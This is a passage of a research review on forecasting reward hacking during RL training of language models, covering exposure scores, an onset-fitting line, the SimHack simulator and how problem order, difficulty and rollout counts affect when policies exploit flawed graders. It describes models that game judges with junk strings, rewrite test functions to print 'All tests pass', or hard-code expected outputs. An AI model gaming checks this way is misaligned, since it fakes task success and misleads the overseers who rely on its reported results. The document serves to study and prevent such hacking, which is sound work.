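Exposure predicted exploitation much less well on easy problems. The 12 runs on the easy pool used the same judges and planted policies but produced no exploitation, although some shortcuts there had exposures of up to 9.4. On hard problems, training amplified shortcuts with less than a quarter of that exposure. A shortcut that earned nine rewards per step from the start was easy to detect, but 300 steps of training did not amplify it.

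Each of these 12 runs had a counterpart that differed only in the problems used for training. In seven of the pairs, training exploited a shortcut on the hard problems but none on the easy ones. The reverse never happened (*p* = 0.016, or 0.031 after a correction for running several tests). The judges accepted 14.7% of junk responses in each set of problems, so they were not stricter on the easy ones.

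The advantage formula described earlier explains the difference. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a rewarded shortcut got about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems, where fewer other responses in its group earned a reward.

The contrast between hard and easy problems is larger when the judge sometimes rejects the shortcut. Suppose a judge accepts a shortcut on 61% of problems. If the judge accepts 20% of all outputs, as on hard problems, the shortcut's average advantage is (0.61 − 0.20)/√(0.20 × 0.80), or about 1.0. If the judge accepts 64% of all outputs, as on easy problems, the average advantage is about −0.06. Training would then make the shortcut slightly rarer, however many rewards it earned. Even a shortcut that the judge accepted 90% of the time would have an average advantage of only 0.54 on easy problems, compared with 1.75 on hard ones.

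Lyu and colleagues built this into a second score, which multiplies the propensity *p̂* by the average advantage:

expected-advantage score = *p̂* × (*a* − *q*₀) / √(*q*₀(1 − *q*₀))

Here *a* is the shortcut's acceptance rate and *q*₀ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that the judge accepts. A developer can measure both before training. The score has no adjustable weights, and it raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993. It also ranked the winner first in all 12 main runs and all six runs with two planted shortcuts.

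Most of the improvement came from the easy pool, where the score correctly gave low ranks to common shortcuts that training did not amplify. On hard problems alone, the AUC rose only from 0.984 to 0.988. Lyu and colleagues also treated this score as a secondary analysis outside their five main tests. The correction is well motivated, but it has not been tested as stringently as exposure.

The hard and easy pools also drew on two collections, DeepScaleR and MATH, in different proportions. On DeepScaleR problems alone, the starting policy's pass rate was still much lower on hard problems (18% to 22%) than on easy ones (53% to 59%), so the explanation by advantage doesn't depend on the mixture. But Lyu and colleagues did not train on pools drawn from a single collection, so some other feature of the problems may have contributed.

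### How many rewards does a takeover need?

On hard problems, the lowest exposure at which any shortcut took off in the main runs was 1.92 rewarded rollouts per step. That figure came from the first four judges, so the nine runs with three other judges could test it as a threshold. It correctly predicted whether a shortcut would take off in eight of the nine. In the other run, which used a judge called General-Verifier, the highest exposure was 2.74 but no shortcut took off.

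The level predicts whether a run will end in exploitation better than it predicts whether training will amplify a particular shortcut. Of the 13 main runs on hard problems in which at least one shortcut reached the level, 12 ended in exploitation, compared with none of the eight seeded runs below it. But training amplified only 14 of the 24 shortcuts above the level. In nine of the other ten cases, it amplified a shortcut with a higher exposure in the same run instead. A shortcut's high exposure can therefore correctly indicate that training will exploit the grader, even if it does so through a different shortcut.

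Winners with higher exposures also took off sooner. Lyu and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of exposure and onset, which gives roughly:

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure¹·⁰³

Doubling a shortcut's exposure halves the time to onset, as it would if onset required a fixed number of rewards. In the main runs, however, that number ranged from 234 to 804. The shortcuts exploited first earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate, because they became more common before onset. In a separate check, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every unboxed answer, and the policy began to exploit it after about 300 accepted samples.

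They used the fitted line to record a 90% window for each later prediction, such as steps 44 to 153 for an exposure of 3.33. All nine winners that they predicted correctly in later runs took off inside their windows, but windows this wide are not hard to hit. The winners in the six runs with two planted shortcuts consistently took off early. They needed a similar number of rewards but gained speed faster, perhaps because fewer planted shortcuts were competing with them.

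The fitted line also shows that the 1.92 level depends partly on the length of the runs. For an exposure of 0.5, it predicts onset at about step 570, long after these runs had ended. Nobody has checked whether the line is accurate that late in training, but a shortcut that training has not exploited by step 300 might still be exploited by step 1,000.

Shortcuts with higher exposure did not multiply faster early in training, even though exposure was related to onset. Lyu and colleagues compared each shortcut's share of responses at the start with its share shortly before the first takeover. The proportional change had almost no correlation with exposure (−0.04) and a weak one with acceptance rate (0.28), because planted strings faded unless the judge accepted them. Much of exposure's ability to predict onset may therefore come from common shortcuts starting with a larger share of responses,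 rather than from faster growth.

### Would the ranking hold for other shortcuts?

Thirteen of the fourteen planted shortcuts are fixed strings that the model can copy, and the other, gibberish, is new random text for each problem. None of them requires the model to understand the problem. Many other shortcuts are less separate from the task. For example, a response can flatter the reader or praise itself and still contain a good answer.

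In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts of this kind. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, with a judge that scored each response for quality. In each run, they added a bonus of 0.5 for one feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a rigid format. They tested each feature on one set of instruction-following tasks and one set of medical questions, for eight runs in total.

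The bonus was always the same size, but hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues computed an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. The ratio is above 1 if the feature is more common in good responses and below 1 if it is more common in bad ones. For favoured words, it was 1.09 on the instruction-following tasks, where hacking began at step 116, and 0.57 on the medical questions, where hacking began at step 460. Within each set of tasks, hacking began earliest for the feature with the highest ratio and latest for the one with the lowest.

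With three runs in each set, this would happen by chance one time in 36. It also fits the account based on advantage, in which a feature that tends to come with bad answers loses part of its bonus to a lower quality score and so beats the group average less often. But each feature had only one run per set of tasks, and features that go with good answers may also have been more common at the start. The odds ratio also comes from the first 60 steps of training, so a developer screening a model before training would have to estimate it from the starting policy's samples.

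Two of the eight runs showed no hacking. One rewarded blessings on instruction-following tasks, and the other rewarded the rigid format on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to find in time, which would be a case of low exposure.

The rigid format also spread unusually slowly after onset on the instruction-following tasks. When asked to produce each feature, the model succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for the other three but in only 66% for the format. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, the exploit types that appeared late were also generally more complicated. Exposure partly reflects skill, since a model rarely samples what is difficult for it. But two shortcuts with equal exposure may still spread at different speeds if one is harder to reproduce on a new problem. The junk strings were a poor test of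 this because none of them requires any work on the problem.

Judges are changing too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model and the largest judge in the study by Lyu and colleagues, still accepted a lone brace on 84.7% of the problems, but almost none of the other strings. Qwen3.8-27B, released later that year, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Even at the highest propensity Lyu and colleagues had measured for those two strings, the exposure would have been below 0.17, so they did not train against this judge. It may still have exploitable flaws, because the audit tested only 14 known kinds of junk, most of them from work on older judges.

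A developer can rank only the shortcuts they have thought of, and a stronger policy might find others. The shortcut that a model picks up in fine-tuning may also differ from the one it would have found on its own. In *Countdown-Code*, a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen a few cheating examples from o4-mini learned to rewrite the test so that it always passed, much as o4-mini sometimes had. A 3-billion-parameter model that had seen no such examples instead changed the target number to match a sum it could do. The models also differed in size, so the examples may not be the only reason for the difference. But a developer who had listed only ways of tampering with the test would have missed the smaller model's shortcut.

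## How much depends on the rest of the training recipe?

Exposure depends on the starting policy, the grader and the batch size. The developer's choices of problem order, learning rate and data difficulty can also change what happens to the same shortcut. Deng and colleagues studied such choices in 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems, covering 33 recipes. The runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 hours of A100 time.

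The runs used two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs the model could overwrite the tests, and in the other 20 it could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt. Onset again means the step at which half of all rollouts are hacks.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in an almost identical test-overwriting environment. They saw it replace the tests with versions of `run_tests()` that returned immediately, printed the results without checking them, or checked only the simplest examples. A function that returns immediately works on every problem, like the lone brace in the mathematics runs.

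### The same policy under different recipes

Deng and colleagues report that a policy with a higher starting rate can take much longer to reach onset, while a policy that hacks very little at first can amplify the shortcut quickly. They do not name these policies in the text. If the policies are the two sizes of Qwen3, they also differ in how many problems they can solve and how fast they learn. The result would then be a reason not to compare starting rates across models, but it would not show that the starting rate is unimportant within one model.

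Runs that share a starting policy are better evidence. In their main test, Deng and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-4B model with eight recipes. Changing the order of the problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate could shift the onset a great deal. A forecast based only on the starting rate would miss these differences, because that rate was the same for all eight recipes. Exposure would do slightly better because it counts rollouts per step. It would rank the two recipes with extra rollouts as the riskiest but leave the other six tied.

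Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe, so Deng and colleagues set out to predict a range of onset steps for each recipe instead of a single step.

### Simulating behaviour instead of weights

The simulator, SimHack, tracks only the shares of responses to each training problem that are correct, hacking or neither. It does not model the billions of weights in the model being trained. The starting shares come from sampling the policy before training. SimHack then performs the same four operations at each training step.

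1. It picks the problems that the recipe schedules for that step, 16 by default.
2. It draws the rollouts for each problem at random from that problem's three shares. If the shares are 20% correct, 0.1% hacking and 79.9% neither, a group of 16 will usually contain about three correct answers and no hacks.
3. It compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the shares for every problem, including those that it did not sample.

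The update has a multiplicative part and an additive part. Deng and colleagues apply it to log-odds, which can take any value, and then convert the results back into shares. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of hacking on one problem, relative to responses that are neither correct nor hacking. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is:

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + *η*(*A*ₜΔₜ + *b*ₜ)

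Here *η* increases with the learning rate, and *A*ₜ and *b*ₜ depend on the rollouts in the batch. At the first step Δ is zero, so *A*ₜ has no effect and all the movement comes from the additive term *b*ₜ. Once a change has begun, *A*ₜ speeds it up or reverses it. In the example above, adding 1 to the log-odds of hacking raises its share from 0.1% to about 0.27%, and adding 5 raises it to about 13%.

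In both terms, rollouts on one problem can affect other problems. The simulator learns one set of numbers for how strongly a correct or hacking rollout on each problem affects the others, and another for how strongly each problem responds. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore raise the hacking share on a problem that has never produced a hack. A correct answer can also raise or lower the hacking share on other problems, an effect that the simple growth laws left out.

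Estimating every such influence separately would be impractical. The 992 problems and two behaviours give 1,984 combinations, and so about 3.9 million possible influences for each of the two terms. Splitting each influence into a sending part and a receiving part reduces this to about 4,000 numbers per term for each dimension of the representation.

Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to training runs in which they had recorded every rollout. They gave the simulator the actual batches and adjusted its parameters until its predicted shares matched the observed ones as closely as possible. They then held the parameters fixed, entered the starting shares and settings of a new recipe, and ran the simulation 100 times, getting one onset step from each run.

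For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe, and used it to predict the results of the eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. They took only the starting shares from the larger model and estimated how problems influence each other entirely from the smaller one.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Deng and colleagues compared the simulator with the forecasts described earlier, in which five real runs of a recipe predict the median onset of five others. They averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives the error in the median onset as a percentage of the observed median.

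| Recipe for Qwen3-4B | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order, first shuffle | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second shuffle | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
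| **Average** | **11.3%** | **23.5%** |

The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and observed order, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. The second shuffle is the reference runs' recipe with a different model size. Its error was above average, so this overlap doesn't seem to have made the results look better than they should.

Ten runs that vary by chance should not have exactly the same median in every random split, so the two zeros in the first row probably come from the rule that records a run's final step as its onset if hacking never took over. This recipe's learning rate was less than half that of most others, and its runs probably ended before onset. If so, the simulator correctly predicted that hacking would not become dominant in the time available, but the zero error doesn't show how well it predicts timing.

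Recalculating from the published results without that recipe gives an average error of about 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs. The correlations would also fall, to about 0.78 and 0.50, assuming the slow recipe came last in both the forecasts and the real results. The simulator still does better on both measures, but the evidence for its ranking is weaker than it appears from the 0.85 correlation.

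The simulation beat real training runs partly because of how the comparison works. The real-run forecast uses the median of five runs to predict the median of the other five, and both medians are noisy. The median of all ten runs always lies between those two, so a forecaster who knew it would have about half the error. The simulator's error is also about half, so its forecasts were very close to the centre of the ten runs, but this doesn't mean that a simulated run is more informative than a real one.

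A cautious developer may care more about early onsets than typical ones. Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs would reach onset, and used a score that penalises forecasts that are too late four times as heavily as those that are too early. The simulator's forecasts were barely better than those from the five real runs, with an average loss of 7.9% against 8.3%. For the recipe with 32 rollouts per problem, the simulator's loss was nearly four times as high as that of the real runs. Its forecasts are therefore less dependable for deciding how long a run can safely continue.

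### What the simulator needs first

All these forecasts cover the same problems and the same loophole as the reference runs. The simulator's parameters are specific to each problem, so it can't predict how a new problem will affect the others. For the second loophole, Deng and colleagues refitted the simulator on five runs of the smaller model and compared its predictions with five runs of the larger one, using a single recipe. The average errors above therefore come only from test overwriting.

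The reference runs also have to contain hacking, and a detector has to label it. If a small model never finds a shortcut that a larger model could use, developers can't learn from its runs how that shortcut spreads. The method is best suited to a developer who already knows about a loophole, can't easily remove it, and wants to know which recipe will delay the model from exploiting it.

Whether screening saves compute depends on how many recipes the developer wants to compare. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three average runs of the larger model. That figure excludes the roughly one million responses sampled to estimate the larger model's starting shares, about 20 times as many as a default run of average length generates in training. Sampling a response takes less compute than training on it, and the same samples can be reused for every recipe that starts from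 the same policy. But for a single recipe, one real run might take less compute than screening.

### Easy problems first

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to search for an order of problems that would delay hacking. They designed several orders by hand, chose the four with the most promising forecasts, and trained on them. They compared these with four ordinary choices: random order, most-hacked problems first, most-hacked last, and easiest first. Onset came 96.6% later on average with the selected orders, so the model could train almost twice as long before hacking became dominant.

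That average covers very different baselines, one of which was designed to start with the problems most prone to hacking, so the gain over a random order could be larger or smaller than the average. The true delay could also be longer if any runs never reached onset.

The forecasts and real onsets of the eight orders had a correlation of 0.79, but this gives little evidence that the simulator can rank similar orders, such as two good ones. If it had correctly put all four selected orders after all four baselines but arranged each set of four at random, the expected correlation would still have been 0.76. The experiment does show that the simulator can find orders that delay hacking.

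Before the onset of hacking, the selected orders also produced 4.7% more correct code without hacking, in relative terms. Some of that improvement may have come from training for longer before onset.

Hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many of the alternatives. Developers often order problems from easy to hard to help a model learn. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where correct answers are rare and so compete little with a hack.

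GRPO's advantages show how large this effect could be. If one rollout in a group of 16 overwrites the tests and the other 15 compile but fail, the hack has an advantage of 3.75. If eight of the others solve the problem instead, the hack's advantage falls to about 0.85. A random order mixes the two kinds of problem, so updates that favour honest solutions come between updates that strongly favour hacking. An order that ends with hard problems has long stretches without updates that favour honest solutions. This explanation fits the result, but Deng and colleagues did not test it separately.

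### More rollouts per problem

Hacking also began sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem. The simplest explanation is that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. If 0.1% of attempts are hacks at the start, going from 16 to 64 attempts per problem raises the chance of at least one hack in a training step from 23% to 64%.

But using 64 rollouts per problem also quadruples the batch, from 256 rollouts to 1,024. An onset at an earlier step could therefore still come after as many rollouts, or more. A developer with a fixed sampling budget would need a comparison that keeps the batch size fixed by pairing larger groups with fewer problems per step.

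Larger groups can also strengthen the update. On a problem that the policy otherwise always fails, a single hack has an advantage of 3.75 in a group of 16 and about 7.9 in a group of 64. The hack's average push on the policy is its share of rollouts times this advantage, so the push roughly doubles at the same starting rate. Group size matters much less on problems that the policy already solves fairly often. More rollouts may therefore be riskiest on hard problems, where developers also have the most reason to use them because an honest solution may take many attempts to find.

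### Why a rarer failure took over

In the runs where code had to pass only the visible examples, flawed algorithms were more common than hard-coding at the start, but hard-coding overtook them even though both earned the same reward. A forecast based on starting rates alone would have been wrong about which shortcut would become more common.

The most likely reason is that hard-coding transfers more easily from one problem to another. Copying the expected outputs from the prompt works on any problem that shows examples, while a flawed method for colouring a grid is little help with a question about strings. Copying also passes the examples nearly every time if the model does it correctly, whereas a flawed algorithm passes only if its mistake doesn't affect them.

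Deng and colleagues looked for evidence of such transfer in the simulator's additive terms, which estimate how much a rewarded hack on one problem raises hacking on the others. The highest-ranked problem asked for the number of ways to colour a grid, and the model had written separate answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for everything else. The examples from the next two problems are less clear, because they look more like oversimplified algorithms than copied answers. One program returned its input unchanged except when the input was 1, and the other only reversed each string and joined the results.

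The ranking could help a developer decide which problems to inspect first, because it identifies problems that spread hacking, not just those where hacking is common. However, the follow-up runs that Deng and colleagues describe tested different orderings of the problems. Removing the highest-ranked problems and retraining would test the ranking more directly.

### Does easier data prevent hacking?

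Wong and colleagues varied the mix of easy and hard problems rather than their order. They trained Qwen3-4B on three sets of 992 LeetCode problems, with ten runs per set. Before training, the model averaged 20% on the hard set, 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set. The other settings nearly matched Deng and colleagues' default recipe.

Without a monitor to discourage hacking, all ten runs on the hard set learned to hack, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easy set (*p* < 0.001). The difference in how many runs learned to hack is less certain (Fisher exact test, *p* ≈ 0.09).

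Part of the difference may come from how Wong and colleagues define hacking. They count a model as hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers in training, so exploits have to reach a higher level on the easy set, where correct answers are more common. If hacking spreads within a few dozen steps once it starts, as it did in Prime Intellect's experiments, the definition would explain only some of the 70 steps. It matters more for a run in which hacking levels off below the rate of correct answers.

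Other experiments found similar results. Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation on their easy problems, and the hidden word in Prime Intellect's experiment spread fastest when the visible task was too hard to earn any reward. These studies used different models, graders and shortcuts, so the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of the LeetCode environment.

Difficulty can also affect the starting rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, without training them, on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, with opportunities to cheat built into each game. Across most models and games, the models cheated more as the difficulty rose through five levels. The individual rates are rough because there were only ten games for each combination. A screen that used the actual training problems could detect this part of difficulty's effect.

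Screening before training would not detect all of the recipe's effect. Lyu and colleagues measured propensity separately on each set of problems, but they still could not predict from exposure alone that the shortcut would not grow on the easy ones. Wong and colleagues describe the starting policy's hacking rate in their coding environment as zero, so any difference between their three sets was too small to see before training.

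Partial credit might be another way to give honest attempts more reward. Wong and colleagues tested this by rewarding the model for the share of tests it passed, rather than only for passing them all. Hacking developed slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the model hacked nearly as much by the end. It found its first hack at about the same time under both schemes. The delay came afterwards, because the first 50 hacks had a smaller average advantage when other rollouts could also receive some reward. A modest change in advantage can therefore slow the spread of a shortcut without stopping it.

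### From 400 steps to 800

Easier data could also have delayed hacking until after the runs ended. To check this, Wong and colleagues extended all ten easy-set runs from 400 steps to 800. At the default batch size, that gave each model another 102,400 rollouts in which to find the shortcut and be rewarded for it.

Each run's hacking rate on a separate set of test problems was almost the same at 800 steps as at 400, with no statistically significant differences. Wong and colleagues concluded that the easy data had changed what the model learned rather than only slowing its learning.

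That conclusion fits how GRPO works, since each update reinforces a hack less as honest solutions become more common. A model that doesn't hack early in training could therefore become steadily less likely to start.

A less reassuring explanation is the learning rate. The original runs used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate, usually to almost zero by the end of training. Wong and colleagues do not say how they extended the schedule. If the rate stayed close to zero after step 400, the second half of training could barely have changed the model, whether or not it still produced hacks. Repeating the extension with a constant learning rate would distinguish between the two explanations, as would running the easy set for 800 steps from the start with a schedule of that length.

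## When do the screen and the training run disagree?

A screen can find a shortcut that training never amplifies, or find nothing before a run in which a shortcut takes over. Researchers have described apparent cases of both errors. To judge such a case, we need to know how often the starting policy took the shortcut, how many samples that rate came from, how long training lasted and how common the shortcut was at the end. Researchers often don't report the starting rate or the sample size, and without both we can't conclude that a screen would have been wrong.

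### Exploits that Qwen models were slow to learn

Lyu and colleagues report the best-measured false alarm. The strings they planted earned up to nine rewards per step on easy problems, but the model's use of them stayed flat for 300 steps. EleutherAI saw what looked like a broader failure to amplify exploits when it tried to teach Qwen3 models to hack.

EleutherAI trained models, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, on about 750 coding problems built like those in its importance-sampling test. The problems covered 26 types of exploit, from inserting a certain string as a comment to altering the test inputs before the grader used them to compute the expected outputs. Every prompt included a hint about the flaw. EleutherAI tried single attempts, second attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to hack very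 slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

Some of that slow growth wasn't hacking. EleutherAI measured hacking as the gap between the flawed grader's reward and a secure grader's. In one run, this gap rose about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed grader's tests missed.

EleutherAI gives no starting rate, sample size, run length or final rate for these runs, so we can't tell whether a screen would have raised a false alarm. The exploits may have been common at the start without becoming more common, or they may have been so rare that training seldom rewarded them.

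EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to the next. It fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b each found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS-20b still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%. A screen that prompted for exploits would have rated the two models equally risky, although GPT-OSS-20b was at least five times as likely to hack unprompted.

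However, Qwen3 models can learn to hack quickly in another environment. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Qwen3-8B on LeetCode problems where it could overwrite the tests, and after 200 steps it hacked in 75.2% of responses. All of their problems shared one loophole, so a trick that worked on one would work on the rest. EleutherAI's problems had 26 loopholes, so an exploit rewarded on one problem was often useless on the next. That difference may explain the slow learning on EleutherAI's problems better than any trait of the Qwen family.

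### Trying to rewrite the tests and failing

Wu and Tang's main experiments used two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The reward was again half a point for code that compiles plus three points for passing the tests. The models could overwrite `run_tests()`, but the prompt never suggested it. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step.

From the first step, both models rewrote the test function in "a large fraction" of rollouts (Wu and Tang give no figure), but most of these attempts failed. Over roughly steps 10 to 25, the models rewrote the tests less and tried to solve the problems instead. After about step 25, rewriting increased again and became the main behaviour. By the end, Phi hacked in 99.9% of responses to test problems and Llama in 78.9%. The same three phases appeared in five runs of each model with different random seeds.

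The early attempts failed because they contained real tests. In one example from step 5, Phi had to write a function that checks whether two strings are exactly one edit apart. It added three tests of its own, one of which wrongly required the function to return false for "abc" and "abdc", which are one insertion apart. The program failed its own test and earned only 0.5. By step 100, Phi's test function just printed "All tests pass", so it couldn't fail, and the program earned 3.5.

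The starting policy therefore often wrote a test function, but the grader almost never accepted these attempts, so they added almost nothing to exposure. Many of them may not have been attempts to cheat, since programmers often write a few tests with their code. A screen that counted every rewrite would have predicted that the shortcut would eventually take over, but it would have based that prediction on attempts that were rarely rewarded.

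Wu and Tang suggest that honest solving during the retreat taught the models what a passing output looks like, which made their later hacks more effective. A simpler explanation is that tests that can't fail were present from the start, hidden among the more common tests that could. Here is an invented example:

| Type of response | Share at the start | Share that earns full reward |
|---|---|---|
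| Solution without tests | 59.7% | 5% |
| Solution with real tests | 40% | 2% |
| Solution with tests that can't fail | 0.3% | 100% |

The average success rate is about 4%. Programs with real tests succeed less often than that, so training makes them rarer, while programs with tests that can't fail succeed far more often and become more common. The total share of rewrites therefore falls from 40.3% at first and then rises again, even though no new strategy appears. This explanation assumes that real tests lower a program's chance of success, which would happen if a mistaken test could make a correct solution fail.

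Wu and Tang give no starting rate for tests that can't fail, so the experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Their control runs, in which they trained both models without access to the test function and gave them access only afterwards, offer a hint. Phi then hacked in 2.5% of responses and Llama in 1.9%, although neither had been rewarded for it in these runs. At 2%, a step of 256 rollouts would contain about five hacks, and a screen of a few hundred responses would almost certainly find some.

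Whether this case counts as a false alarm depends on when training stops. A run that ended at step 20 would have shown a decline in rewriting.

Whether training amplifies a shortcut also depends on how much reward honest solutions earn. When Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, did return. They then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. Changing this limit doesn't change the starting policy or the problems, so a screen would have given the same result at every limit.

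### From 0.0% to half of all responses

The clearest apparent miss is in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, where hacking rose from 0.0% before training to 49.8% after it (the average of three training runs). The starting model was Qwen3-4B, the loophole was again an overwritten `run_tests()`, and each run had 200 steps of 256 rollouts.

The test set had only 150 problems, and the starting model probably answered each one once under each prompt prefix. Its accuracies under the four prefixes were 38.0%, 43.3%, 37.3% and 39.3%, which match 57, 65, 56 and 59 correct answers out of 150. If it answered each problem once, the 0.0% hack rate means no hacks in 150 responses, and the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 2%. At a 2% rate, training would have produced about five hacks in its first step.

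A sample of this size can miss rare hacks. In *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), an earlier experiment with the same model and loophole, Qwen3-4B hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of responses before training. At that rate, 150 responses would contain no hacks or attempts 87% of the time, and the 600 responses under all four prefixes would contain none 58% of the time.

| Study of Qwen3-4B | Hacking before training | Sample before training | Hacking after 200 steps |
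|---|---|---|---|
| *The Persona Hierarchy Model* | 0.0% | Probably 150 responses per prefix | 49.8% |
| *Steering RL Training* | 0.09%, including attempts | At least 1,053 responses | About 79% |
| Wu and Tang | Not given | Not given | 79.0% |

The sample size in the second row is the smallest that could give a rate rounding to 0.09%. The 79% excludes another 14% of responses, in which the model overwrote the tests but also solved the problem.

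At a starting rate of 0.09%, a run of 51,200 rollouts would contain about 46 shortcut responses even if the rate never rose, or one every four or five steps. In *Steering RL Training*, the model discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, when it would already have produced roughly 20 of them. The jump from 0.0% is therefore weak evidence that training created a new behaviour. At the 0.09% rate, a sample of 4,000 responses would have had about a 97% chance of including the shortcut.

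Finding the shortcut would still not have shown whether training would amplify it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* also trained the same starting policy with a KL penalty of weight 0.05. Hacking stayed at 0.0% in all three runs, a far better result than Moya and colleagues' guarantee ensures at so small a weight. But the penalty also removed most of the accuracy gain from training. Under the training prefix, accuracy rose from 38.0% to only 40.7%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty.

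Another penalty held hacking to 0.2% and kept most of the accuracy, at 44.2%. It applied only to the model's behaviour without a system message, while training used a different prefix. Each of these final rates again comes from 150 problems and three runs, so the evaluation could have missed a little hacking. But the same starting policy ended up hacking in almost none of its responses or in half of them, depending on a term in the training objective.

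### Did the models need to see cheating first?

*Countdown-Code* has a better control for where a shortcut comes from. Only 187 of its fine-tuning examples, about 1.2%, showed cheating. The models' cheating rate was close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but most of the larger ones learned to exploit the loophole within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96.3% of responses when it always chose its most likely token, and in 85.0% at a temperature of 1.

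When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero throughout. Reinforcement learning without any of this fine-tuning didn't produce cheating in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either. A small number of cheating examples was therefore enough to turn almost no cheating into near-total cheating.

The original model may have had no support for cheating until fine-tuning supplied it, but a very low starting rate would have given the same result. *Countdown-Code* describes the rate before reinforcement learning as nearly zero without giving a figure or a sample size, so we can't tell which explanation is correct. A rate of 1% is also hard to tell from zero on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%.

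A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheated as often as its examples did, in 1.2% of responses, and every attempt worked. With 256 rollouts per step, its exposure would be about three. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their junk strings would then predict onset at about step 90, close to the observed onset. If the original model cheated in 0.01% of responses, the line would predict onset at about step 12,000, but the runs lasted at most 625 steps. The line comes from a different model and task, so the agreement at step 90 may be a coincidence. Still, a model that already used the shortcut in 0.01% of responses could easily have finished the run without amplifying it.

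The two models that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone must have been able to cheat in some way from the start. But the smaller one always changed the target number and never touched the test file, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test. A model may therefore use one way of cheating often enough for training to amplify it and another too rarely, so a screen should estimate a separate rate for each.

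### How much of training is reweighting?

Many researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly reweights what a model already samples. If so, a shortcut that appears after training was already there before it, and a larger screen could have found it. Wu and colleagues calculate what perfect reweighting would do to correct answers. The calculation uses only the reward, so it applies equally to a shortcut that the grader accepts.

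Take a single prompt, and let *c* be the share of the starting policy's responses that earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Suppose training finds the best possible trade-off between the average reward and a KL penalty with weight β. It then multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by the same factor:

*M* = e^(1/β) / (1 − *c* + *c*e^(1/β))

A weaker penalty makes *M* larger, but *M* cannot exceed 1/*c*, because at that point every response earns a reward. Rewarded responses keep the same proportions relative to each other, so a shortcut that always earns a reward and starts at rate *p* can reach at most *p*/*c*.

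| Shortcut's starting rate on the prompt | Other responses that earn a reward | Highest rate the shortcut can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | None | 100% |
| 0.0001% | None | 100% |

So even perfect reweighting would produce both kinds of disagreement. A screen can find a shortcut that stays rare because honest solutions earn most of the reward, and it can miss a one-in-a-million shortcut that becomes dominant because nothing else earns any reward. The rare words in Prime Intellect's forest stories belong in the third row, since no other word earned the hidden reward. Real training would have difficulty reaching the limit in the last row, because a shortcut can't be rewarded until the model samples it.

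The averages in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* show a similar pattern. Correct answers rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, and hacks rose to 49.8%. The paper counts a response as a hack only if its solution is wrong, so the two categories don't overlap, and together they made up about 95% of responses. Hacking mostly replaced failures rather than correct answers, as we would expect from reweighting if the shortcut spreads on problems the model can't solve. Only the rates for each problem could confirm this.

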